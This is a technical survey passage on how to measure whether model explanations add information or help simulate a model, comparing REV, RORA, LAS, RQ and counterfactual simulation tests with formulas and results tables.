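Suppose a question's answer is True or False, and the best model in the family gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 from the question alone. With natural logarithms, its penalty is 0.69. After the model reads the explanation, the probability rises to 0.8 and the penalty falls to 0.22, so the explanation carries 0.47 of usable information. If someone encrypts the explanation, the probability stays at 0.5 and the usable information is zero.

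Measuring probabilities also picks up changes that accuracy misses. If an explanation raises the probability of the right answer from 0.55 to 0.95, accuracy stays the same because the model would have picked that answer anyway, but the log loss falls by 0.55. The value for a single case is negative when the explanation makes the model less confident in the label.

### How REV uses a vacuous rationale as its baseline

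Chen and colleagues take $C$ to be a vacuous rationale that contains only the question and the label, so anything a real rationale adds to it should be new.

To write the vacuous rationales for commonsense questions, they used a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained to turn a question and its answer into a statement. For SNLI, they filled in a template such as "premise implies hypothesis" and had another model paraphrase the result so that the evaluators couldn't simply learn the template's wording.

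They then fine-tuned two copies of T5 Large to output the label. One copy, $g'$, reads only the vacuous rationale $b$. The other, $g$, reads $b$ together with the real rationale $r$. REV is the difference between their log-probabilities for the label:

$$\mathrm{REV}(x,y,r)=\log g[r,b](y)-\log g'[b](y)$$

The score for a dataset is the average over its test cases. Suppose the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, and $g'$ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6, while $g$ gives it 0.9 when its input also includes the fact that cold air slows spoilage. REV for this case is then 0.41. A rationale that only repeats the vacuous sentence leaves the probability near 0.6 and scores about 0. A rationale supporting the pantry that lowers the probability to 0.3 scores −0.69.

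Although the label is in its input, $g'$ isn't certain of it because $g'$ doesn't read the question or the options. It reads "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" and has to output the part of the sentence that answers a question it hasn't seen, and that part could just as well be "personal mushrooms".

The scores on QuaRTz fit this reading. Human rationales there have an average REV of 1.39. Since $\log g[r,b](y)$ is never above zero, REV can't exceed the penalty for $g'$, so that penalty must average at least 1.39. A model that split its probability evenly between the two options of each QuaRTz question would have a penalty of only 0.69. The baseline evaluator did worse than that, as one would expect if it had no access to the options.

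### REV compared with LAS and RQ

Chen and colleagues compared REV with LAS and with RQ (rationale quality), a simpler score from Sarah Wiegreffe, Ana Marasović and Noah Smith. RQ is the ordinary explanation gain with the gold label $y^*_i$ in place of the task model's label, and it makes no adjustment for leakage:

$$\mathrm{RQ}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbb{1}[y^*_i\mid x_i,\hat{e}_i]-\mathbb{1}[y^*_i\mid x_i]\big)$$

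On ECQA, all three metrics gave the human rationales the highest score. Vacuous rationales also scored high on LAS and RQ but low on REV, as they should by construction. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller evaluators, the vacuous rationales scored higher than the human ones on LAS, 0.425 to 0.365 (they report LAS as a fraction, so 0.425 is 42.5 points). The vacuous rationales scored 0.402 on RQ and 0.013 on REV, compared with 0.425 and 0.284 for the human ones.

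The metrics also ranked rationales generated by T5 Large differently. One version of the model chose a label and then explained it, and another wrote the explanation first and then picked the most likely option given that text. LAS and RQ scored the version that explained first higher, while REV scored the version that chose its label first higher. Crowd workers' ratings of 230 examples matched REV's ranking. However, the workers were asked whether each rationale justified the answer and how much it added beyond the question and answer, which are the two things that Chen and colleagues designed REV to measure. The match shows that REV does roughly what its designers intended, but not whether the preferred explanations would help anyone predict the model.

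A second comparison used 250 rationales that GPT-3 had written for the gold answers to CommonsenseQA questions. Crowd workers had already judged whether each rationale supported the answer. Chen and colleagues took a positive REV score to mean that the rationale supported the answer, and found that REV matched the workers in 80% of cases. LAS was positive for 35% of the rationales and RQ for 23%, and more than half of the scores on each were zero. A zero on these metrics is ambiguous, because the evaluator may have known the answer without the rationale.

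The 80% figure is limited evidence for REV. It doesn't test whether REV can measure new information, because it concerns only whether a rationale supports the label, and a bare restatement of the answer does that too. The 250 rationales were also a high-quality set. If the workers judged most of them supportive, a metric that gave every rationale a positive score would also have agreed with them often.

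### Odd scores for single rationales

Chen and colleagues tested whether REV penalizes text that mentions the label without explaining it. They took 250 gold labels from ECQA and looked up sentences about them in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements. These sentences had an average REV of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human rationales on the same questions.

The averages are far apart, but some individual scores are strange. For a question about where you would put a car near your house, the human rationale, which says that a driveway is near the house and that a car can go there, scored 0.48, while the GenericsKB sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43. For a question about where people keep old pictures, the generated rationale "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" scored 0.34. That rationale is effectively vacuous, but it scored slightly higher than a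 human rationale explaining that people go to space in a specially designed vehicle called a space shuttle (0.32).

These scores make more sense if the evaluator's main difficulty is finding the label in the vacuous sentence. A rationale that opens with "Driveways" or "Attic" points to the right word, even if the rest is false or uninformative. This can't be the whole explanation, because another GenericsKB sentence, "Bark is covering", also opens with the label and scored −4.37.

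Jiang and colleagues used the question itself as the rationale and got a REV score of 0.436, higher than the 0.284 they found for human rationales on ECQA. They attribute this to REV never giving the evaluator the question, which a human judge would always have. The question doesn't explain why the answer is right, but an evaluator that can compare it with the vacuous sentence can identify the label as the part missing from the question.

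### RORA's objection to REV

REV requires the vacuous rationale to leave some uncertainty about the label, and Jiang and colleagues object that it often doesn't. If $g'$ can already predict the label from the vacuous rationale, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B)$ is close to zero, and even a perfect explanation can add almost no information.

This is most likely when every question has the same set of possible labels. In StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the answer is always True or False. One of the questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The vacuous rationale is that he could, and an evaluator can turn this into "True" without knowing the question.

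The same thing probably happened on e-SNLI, where a vacuous rationale states that one sentence implies or contradicts another and the label is "entailment" or "contradiction". The average REV there was 0.08 for human rationales and less than 0.01 for generated ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the rationales, most of which follow a template and give no reasoning. Templates are common, but REV would also be close to zero for excellent rationales if the baseline had already given the label away, so we can't tell from the scores which cause is responsible.

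### How RORA works

Jiang and colleagues drop the vacuous baseline and compare the rationale with the question alone. This brings back the original problem, because a rationale that states the label will then score very highly. They therefore think of a rationale as a leaking part $R_L$ and a remainder $R_R$, and try to measure only the remainder:

$$S(R)=I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_R\to Y\mid X)$$

The two parts are usually mixed in the same sentence, so the researchers can't just cut one out. Instead, they use three steps to train an evaluator to ignore the leaking words.

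RORA first trains a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone. On StrategyQA, this model was FastText, a very simple text classifier. RORA then applies integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, and averages each word's contribution over the whole dataset. Words whose average is above a threshold count as leaking. RORA uses a weak model because a weak model can learn shortcuts, such as the word "True", but probably can't follow an argument.

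Jiang and colleagues next rewrite the leaking words. They train a T5 model to fill in the blanked-out words of a rationale from the question, the label and the rest of the text. The model then fills in the same blanks once for each possible label, which produces one copy of the dataset per label. In the True copy, a rationale that ended "The answer is False" might now end "The answer is True", while the correct label and the rest of the reasoning stay the same. Within each copy, the evaluator can no longer infer the correct label from the leaking words.

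Finally, they train the evaluator $\Phi$ on all the copies together, with a penalty from a method called invariant risk minimization:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi)=\sum_{e}\Big(\mathcal{L}^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\mathcal{L}^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big)$$

$\mathcal{L}^e$ is the ordinary prediction loss on copy $e$, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the evaluator's output. If scaling the output up or down would improve predictions on one of the copies, the gradient isn't zero and the evaluator incurs a penalty weighted by $\lambda$. An evaluator that relies on words whose meaning changes from copy to copy can't easily be optimal on every copy at once, so the penalty pushes it toward the words that stay the same.

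A second evaluator, $\Theta$, learns to predict the label from the question alone. The RORA score is the average difference between the two on test cases, with the rationales in their original wording:

$$\hat{S}(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\Phi}(y\mid x,r)-\log p_{\Theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that a simpler alternative, blanking out the leaking words, can still leak the label through the blanks themselves. English puts negation on the auxiliary verb, so a blank before the main verb often means that the missing word was something like "didn't", and the evaluator learns to use this.

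The small model may also flag words that belong to a real argument. Jiang and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because the T5 model usually restores a word that depends more on the question than on the label. But T5 would still rewrite a word in the argument that is strongly tied to one label, and the evaluator would learn to ignore it.

### The test on StrategyQA

Jiang and colleagues scored four kinds of rationale on StrategyQA. The human rationale is the list of relevant facts in the dataset. For the Chuck Norris question, the facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The other three are the same facts with "The answer is True" added at the end, the vacuous rationale, and "The answer is True" on its own. A good metric should give the first two about the same score and the last two much lower scores. The unprotected version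 of RORA skips all three steps and trains $\Phi$ directly on the original rationales.

| Metric | Human facts | Facts plus answer | Vacuous | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa evaluators | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Unprotected version | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
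| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA ranks the explanations in the expected order. Without a correction for leakage, a bare answer scores 0.673. An even guess between True and False has a penalty of 0.69, so the bare answer removes nearly all the uncertainty, and adding facts to it makes no difference to the score. LAS is undefined for the two kinds of explanation that state the answer, because none of those explanations falls into the non-leaking group.

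REV probably does badly here because of its low ceiling. The vacuous sentence already determines the answer to most questions, so the human facts add nothing and score slightly below zero. "The answer is True" gets the highest score because it supplies the answer to the remaining questions, even though it gives no reason for that answer.

RORA doesn't remove the leak completely. With T5-Base as the evaluator, the bare answer still scores a third as high as the human facts. With DeBERTa, another language model, it scores about 6% as high. The human facts score more than three times as high with DeBERTa as with T5-Base, although the text is identical. Usable information depends on the model reading the text, so RORA scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

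RORA's scores also depend on its settings. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for flagging a word from 0.1 to 0.01 in the DeBERTa version, the score for vacuous rationales dropped to about zero. Values of $\lambda$ above 100 made the evaluator ignore nearly everything and pushed all the scores toward zero. Between these extremes, the ranking of the rationales was stable. They chose the threshold by checking a small sample of the training data, so anyone applying RORA to a new dataset would need to do the same.

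### RORA and REV on ECQA

On ECQA, the answer options change from question to question, so a word like "True" can't reveal the label across the dataset. Jiang and colleagues replaced FastText with a small recurrent network that compares the rationale with each option. RORA scored the human rationales at 1.30, the same rationales with the answer attached at 1.33, vacuous rationales at 0.325 and bare answers at 0.025.

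REV ranked these four in nearly the same order, so it doesn't fail here as it did on StrategyQA. Jiang and colleagues explain that a REV evaluator is given only the rationale, so it can't predict the label with certainty when the options vary. Bare answers had the highest LAS score, 0.506.

The human rationales from CoS-E scored 0.398 on RORA, not far above the vacuous ones. This agrees with Sun and colleagues, who sorted CoS-E rationales by hand and found that most add no background knowledge. The small gap might also mean that RORA still scores vacuous sentences too high on this kind of question.

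### Agreement with human raters

Jiang and colleagues also had four language models write rationales for 229 StrategyQA questions. Three crowd workers rated each rationale from −1 (doesn't justify the answer) to 3 (gives enough additional information).

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
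| Unprotected version | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as the human raters, but so do RQ and the unprotected version. REV comes close to reversing the order. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and differ greatly in ability, so ranking them is an easy test.

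Judging single rationales is harder. The correlation between RORA scores and human ratings was 0.36, against 0.05 for REV. RORA is clearly better, but its scores account for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. If the scores and ratings were both roughly normally distributed, RORA scores would put two random rationales in the same order as the raters did around 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averages of three crowd workers' ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation, but RORA still seems much better suited to comparing large sets of explanations than to judging one.

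REV's figure of 0.05 does not necessarily conflict with its 80% agreement in the earlier test, because the two tests measure different things on different data. The 80% came from yes-or-no judgments of support on multiple-choice questions. The 0.05 came from ratings of how much a rationale adds on true-or-false questions, where the vacuous baseline tends to give the label away.

### Do they still test simulation?

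A simulator has to predict the task model's label even when that label is wrong, but Chen and colleagues trained the REV evaluators on gold labels and human rationales. Jiang and colleagues also used gold labels for RORA. It isn't obvious that either metric measures anything about a model's behavior.

REV can at least score a rationale for a wrong answer. Its evaluators learn from gold labels, but at test time $y$ is the task model's prediction. One T5 model predicted that people are normally in a "hotel room" when they take a bath, and generated the rationale "Bathing is normally done in hotel rooms." The rationale's REV score was 0.32. Its RQ score was −1 because it led the RQ evaluator away from the gold label. Chen and colleagues list REV's ability to reward explanations of incorrect predictions as a limitation, but a simulation test requires it, because the simulator needs explanations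 that reveal the model's answer even when it is wrong.

They found the same pattern with larger models from 2022. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA answered commonsense questions after writing out their reasoning. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99. Within each model, correct and incorrect answers also had similar scores. REV was measuring how well the reasoning supported the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

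The larger obstacle for REV is its baseline. Both evaluators receive a sentence that already contains the label, so neither has to predict it as a simulator does. The evaluators have also learned from human annotators what a good reason looks like. Suppose a model picks the longest option and its explanation states this. A simulator could use that explanation to predict the model's answers on many other questions, but the explanation does not resemble the rationales in ECQA, and a REV evaluator would probably gain little information from it.

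Chen and colleagues also added noise to the task model's inputs, which made its labels and rationales steadily worse. LAS changed less than the other metrics. The researchers suggest that its simulator, which trains on the task model's outputs, had overfitted to the bad labels and rationales. If the goal is to predict the model, though, the simulator should learn the model's errors too, and a score that stays high may be correct.

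RORA is closer to a simulation test, because it compares predictions made with the explanation to predictions made from the question alone. In the published experiments, however, the label was always the gold one, and the four language models wrote rationales for answers the researchers supplied. For example, one question was whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, and the gold answer was True. Asked to explain it, GPT-3.5 replied that it could give no rationale because the answer "is not accurate". A score for that text measures how well it supports the gold answer, but can't measure how well it explains GPT-3.5's own answer, which would apparently have been different.

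RORA's design does not seem to require gold labels. A researcher could instead train both evaluators to predict the task model's answers, and rewrite the leaking words for each answer the model might give. This would measure the explanation gain with the leak removed. It would take considerable work, because each new set of rationales needs its own small model, rewriting model and evaluator, and only the evaluator that reads the question alone can be reused.

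*WeNLEX* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, made this change to RQ. It gives CheXagent, a model that reads medical images, the image, the explanation, or both, and measures how often CheXagent reaches the same prediction as the classifier being explained. It treats the share of correct predictions from the explanation alone as a sign of quality, whereas LAS uses a correct prediction from the explanation alone to decide that the explanation leaks.

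### New information in work since 2025

Recent papers have taken up the idea of measuring information gain more than they have REV or RORA themselves. *Chart-RVR* (2025), on models that answer questions about charts, scores a written chain of reasoning by how much it raises the probability that a large vision-language model gives to the correct answer:

$$\Delta\log P=\log P(y^*\mid x,a)-\log P(y^*\mid x)$$

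Here $x$ is the chart with its question and $a$ is the reasoning. The formula has the same form as the unprotected version of RORA, in which a bare answer scored 0.673 and the human facts alone scored 0.121, so a chain of reasoning can score well just by stating the answer. *Chart-RVR* reports the score only for questions the model answered correctly, where the gold label and the model's label are the same. That avoids the problem of gold labels but leaves out the mistakes, where users tend to need an explanation most. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) uses the same formula as one of several checks on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning.

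The formula has also been used in training. *LegalΔ* (2025) trains a model to answer legal questions with a reward that includes $\log\frac{p(a\mid q,r)}{p(a\mid q)}$, the gain in the log probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ from reasoning $r$. A model could raise this term by writing the answer into its reasoning, so the term can't by itself train the model to give better reasons. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a closely related quantity, pointwise mutual information, to measure how informative a chain of reasoning is.

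*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) directly measures the usable information in rationales on seven datasets and finds a correlation of 0.895 with the rationales' average length. This is weak evidence that longer rationales give a model more usable information, because the correlation must depend heavily on two datasets, one for movie-review sentiment (−0.222) and one for arithmetic problems (0.178). The values for the other five datasets all lie between −0.002 and 0.005.

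Other researchers ask a language model to judge whether a rationale says anything new. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists the pieces of information in a rationale that aren't equivalent to the statement it is supposed to support, and the rationale counts as informative if there is at least one. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) has a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters rate misinformation verdicts from 1 to 5 on whether they add knowledge beyond the claim. These methods need no training and no vacuous baseline. Unlike REV and RORA, however, they don't check whether the new information is linked to the label, so it can be irrelevant or false. For example, "Driveways are located in cars" would pass the GPT-4o test.

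Detecting leaks has become simpler only in some settings. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the first point where the correct answer appears in a model's reasoning. For competition mathematics, where answers are whole numbers, a text search is enough. For other questions, a language model looks for a complete statement of the answer. But reasoning can give an answer away long before that point. *READER* (2026) describes a model that labels a text as written by a person or by AI and gives a rationale. A classifier that read only the rationale predicted the verdict 99.97% of the time, and 99.82% of the time after the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human". The remaining descriptions of the text's style still pointed to one verdict or the other. Those descriptions may be the model's actual reasons, but a small model of the kind RORA uses would probably flag many of them as leaks.

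## Keeping explanations away from the test inputs

RORA rewrites the leaking words in a rationale and measures how much the rest helps. Other researchers leave the rationale unchanged but never show the simulator an explanation of the input it is tested on. They argue that the explanation then can't reveal the label, so the score needs no correction. They still measure explanation gain, but on inputs other than the ones explained. However, tests from 2025 and 2026 show that some leakage can remain.

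There are three main procedures.

| Procedure | What the simulator studies first | What it sees at the test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a student model | Hundreds or thousands of inputs with the task model's labels and explanations | A new input | The same kind of model, trained on the same inputs and labels without explanations |
| Teaching people | 16 inputs with labels and explanations | A new input | The same people, after studying the same inputs and labels without explanations |
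| Changing the input | Nothing | One input with its label and explanation, and a changed version of that input | The same material without the explanation, though some studies have no baseline |

### Why real reasons leak too

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) studies highlights, which mark the words in an input that supposedly mattered to the model's prediction. A genuine method might highlight "poorly acted" in a movie review, and those two words alone reveal that the model predicted a negative review. A trivial method might highlight the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one. A simulator that has learned this convention will predict every label correctly. Both kinds of explanation can reveal the label, so the simulator's accuracy can't show which kind it received if it sees them at test time.

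Their main example of this problem is the game in *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020). An explainer gets a text and a classifier's label for it, and sends a few words from the text to a "layperson", which is either a simple linear model or a person. The layperson guesses the label from those words, and the score is the share of guesses that match the classifier's label. On IMDb movie reviews, ten random words gave a score of 67.30%, while the ten words to which the classifier gave the most attention weight gave 93.06%.

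Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together, which lets the two develop a private code. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of an explainer that sends a period for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Treviso and Martins anticipated such codes, so they barred the explainer from sending very common words and hid the classifier's label from it most of the time, showing it in only 20% of cases by the end of training. They also kept the layperson simple, because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. Pruthi and colleagues think these constraints probably solve only part of the problem.

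The results with human laypeople partly support them. The jointly trained explainer sent fewer than three words per text on average. On IMDb, people recovered the classifier's label from these words 96.75% of the time and the machine layperson 98.50% of the time, so both interpreted the words similarly. On SNLI, the machine recovered 93.50% of the labels but people recovered only 58.00%, less than with any other explainer (65.75% to 79.25%). The 35-point gap suggests that the explainer and the machine layperson had learned to use cues that people don't share.

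Pruthi and colleagues go too far when they claim that highlighting by position would get a perfect score in this game. The layperson receives the words as an unordered collection, so it can't tell where in the review they came from. The period and comma would still reach the layperson unless the ban on common words also covered punctuation.

They also doubt that LAS solves the problem by averaging over leaking and non-leaking cases.

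### Training a student model

Pruthi and colleagues compare their test to graduate admissions. Applicants study past applications and their outcomes to work out what the committee wants. If the committee also gave a reason for each decision, applicants should be able to predict future decisions better. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" wouldn't help them.

In the experiments, a task model $f_T$ takes the place of the committee and student models take the place of the applicants. One student, $f_{S,\hat{D}}$, trains on inputs and the task model's labels. Another, $f_{S,\hat{E}}$, trains on the same inputs and labels with explanations added. Both then predict the labels of new inputs without any explanations, and the score is the difference in their simulation accuracy $A$:

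$$A(f_{S,\hat{E}},f_T)-A(f_{S,\hat{D}},f_T),\qquad A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The student needs a way to learn from highlights that it won't have at test time. Attention regularization penalizes the student for attending to words that aren't highlighted. Multitask learning trains it to reproduce the highlights as well as predict the labels.

They first tried this with people as the teachers, using movie reviews in which annotators had marked the telling passages. With 600 training reviews, attention regularization raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the gain shrank to 2.9 points. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks (a correlation of −0.72).

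In the main experiment, seven methods explained a BERT classifier that was 93.5% accurate on IMDb, each by highlighting 10% of the words in a review. One control used random highlights, and the other used trivial highlights, which marked the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. The table gives simulation accuracy for two of the students. The BERT student learned by attention regularization and the BiLSTM, an older type of network, by multitask learning.

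| Highlights | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Gradient norm | 91.6% | 92.4% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Gradient × input | 91.7% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 85.8% |
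| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 93.4% | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

Attention highlights helped the BERT student most, by 2.4 and 2.6 points. Integrated gradients added about 1 point, and LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, added nothing. Trivial highlights lowered the student's score by 8.7 points with 1,000 reviews, presumably because they trained it to attend to the opening of a review regardless of the content. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations can't inflate scores on their test.

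The BiLSTM results with 4,000 reviews don't fit that conclusion. Attention raised accuracy by 7.0 points, but trivial highlights raised it by 6.3 and random ones by 4.7, so most of the gain would have come with any highlights. The extra task may have helped a weak student to train. With 8,000 reviews, attention added 3.2 points and trivial highlights only 0.6. A gain over no explanations is therefore hard to interpret without the gain from random or trivial highlights for comparison.

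The methods' ranking also depends on the student. Across all pairs of students and learning strategies, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A highlight can't contain much, but an explanation in another format could pass the test by listing all of the task model's weights for the student to copy. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only formats that people can understand and by using students whose architectures differ from the task model's. They haven't compared free-text rationales with highlights. They write that a fair comparison would first require making sure that both carry a comparable amount of information.

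### Teaching people with explained examples

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, applied the same principle to tests with human participants. Participants in three earlier studies had predicted the model's output on the same inputs that the explanations described, which makes the task trivial for many explanation methods. For example, LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant can read off the answer.

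The test has four phases. Participants study 16 inputs with gold labels and the model's predictions, then predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and predict the model's output on the same new inputs a second time. The score is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions.

Hase and Bansal used four controls. They separated the explained inputs from the test inputs and included a round without explanations. They also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which kept participants from succeeding by working out the gold label. Finally, they required participants to make a prediction for every input, because otherwise a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs would look better than it is.

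Hase and Bansal say any improvement must come from the explanations. But participants also saw the examples and test inputs a second time, and no group repeated the rounds without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

The 32 participants, all undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, tested five explanation methods on movie reviews and on census records, where the model predicted a person's income. On new inputs, with the two kinds of data combined, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 5.70 points, with a 95% interval of ±9.05. Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, raised it by 0.86 points. The other three methods lowered it by 0.92 to 2.64 points. None of the five changes was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough that the study could have missed a useful effect. Some participants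 said they struggled to remember what they had learned because they couldn't look back at the examples while predicting.

Pruthi and colleagues tried a similar test with 30 crowd workers. Each worker read 40 movie reviews with highlights and predicted the model's output on 20 without them. Accuracy was 75.0% for workers who had seen random highlights, 69.0% for attention highlights and 68.0% for LIME highlights. These differences weren't significant either. One reason they give for using student models instead of people is that a model can learn from thousands of examples.

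A simulation test that replaces the people with a model can still show it explanations alongside the test inputs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) bases its automated test on Hase and Bansal's, but gives the simulator each test input together with its explanation. The test is meant to screen explanation methods before a study with people, and a method whose explanations encoded the label would pass.

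### Why "the answer is C" earns nothing

Suppose a task model always picks the longest option in a multiple-choice question, and on one question that option is C. Three simulators study this question and the model's choice. The first gets nothing else, the second also reads "The answer is C", and the third also reads "C is the longest option."

All three simulators then get a new question, without an explanation, in which A is the longest option. The second simulator has the same information as the first, because the label was already part of the example. It should do no better, so the restatement has a gain of zero. The third simulator has a rule to apply, so it predicts A.

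An explanation that only restates the model's prediction also fails when the simulators are people. Participants in Hase and Bansal's test see the model's predictions on the 16 examples in the first phase, so an explanation that repeats those predictions gives them no new information in the third phase. In both procedures, the baseline simulator has to know the labels of the explained examples. Otherwise, an explanation such as "The answer is C" would earn credit for supplying a label to learn from.

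### Predicting the answer to a changed input

The third procedure is counterfactual simulation, which Hase and Bansal used in 2020 by altering words in movie reviews and values in census records. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to free-text explanations from large language models. The researchers wanted to avoid leakage, and they thought it tedious to read an explanation for every input to understand how a model behaves.

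The researchers first ask the task model a question, such as whether eagles can fly, and it answers yes, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A language model then writes several related questions that the explanation might settle, such as whether penguins can fly. People judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to each new question. They may fill gaps with common knowledge, such as that penguins are birds, but must follow the explanation where it applies. If no answer follows, the researchers label the new question unsimulatable and drop it. They then put the remaining questions to the task model and compare its answers with the ones that people inferred.

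Precision is the share of these questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's answer:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbb{1}\big[h_{e_x}(x')=o_{x'}\big]$$

$C^*$ is the set of simulatable questions, $h_{e_x}(x')$ is the answer people infer for question $x'$ from the explanation $e_x$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. Generality measures how varied the simulatable questions are, using a similarity score $\alpha$ between pairs of them:

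$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'')$$

An explanation that mentions only Muslims and pork lets a reader answer a narrower range of questions than one about all people and all meat, so its generality is lower.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with either reasoning written before the answer or an explanation written after it. On StrategyQA, precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%. On predicting which of two replies people would prefer, with GPT-4 as the simulator, precision ranged from 85.2% to 93.0%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on both tasks, and whether the explanation came before or after the answer made no clear difference.

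In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to get there.

Explanations that people found more plausible weren't more precise. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02, while agreement between raters on plausibility was 0.38. The test does separate good explanations from very bad ones, since precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made the model argue for an answer it had rejected.

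The precision figures lack a baseline. With two possible answers, a simulator might predict 80% of the answers correctly from the original question and answer alone. An explanation that only restates the answer would also be hard to score, because it would usually imply nothing about the new questions, leaving none to count toward precision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add the missing baseline. Their simulators see the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and predict once with the explanation and once without, so a restated answer earns nothing here either. They divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

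$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is a third. The study used 18 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and yes-or-no questions built mostly from tables of data on patients, employees and other people. The changed inputs were real entries that differed from the original in at most two features. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

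Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The normalized gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They stress that a model's own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the substitutes still produced around nine tenths of the gain, so most of it came from reasons that another model could have guessed.

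The gains are less certain for people and for open-ended questions. In Hong and Roth's (2026) *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to changed StrategyQA questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than the gain in accuracy justified. The same kind of explanation helped language models more, raising accuracy by about 15 points for a strong simulator and 30 for a weak one.

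*Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Before training, explanations from the two task models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, didn't help any of the five simulators. After training, they helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### When a good reason does not carry over

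"Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" is a sound reason why a punctured basketball isn't full of air, but it doesn't help predict where a model thinks mushrooms stay fresh. If a student model trained on this explanation and then answered other commonsense questions, the explanation would probably score about as low as "The answer is full of air". Because these tests measure whether explanations generalize as well as whether they inform, a low score can mean either that an explanation is empty or that its reason is good but rarely applies to other questions.

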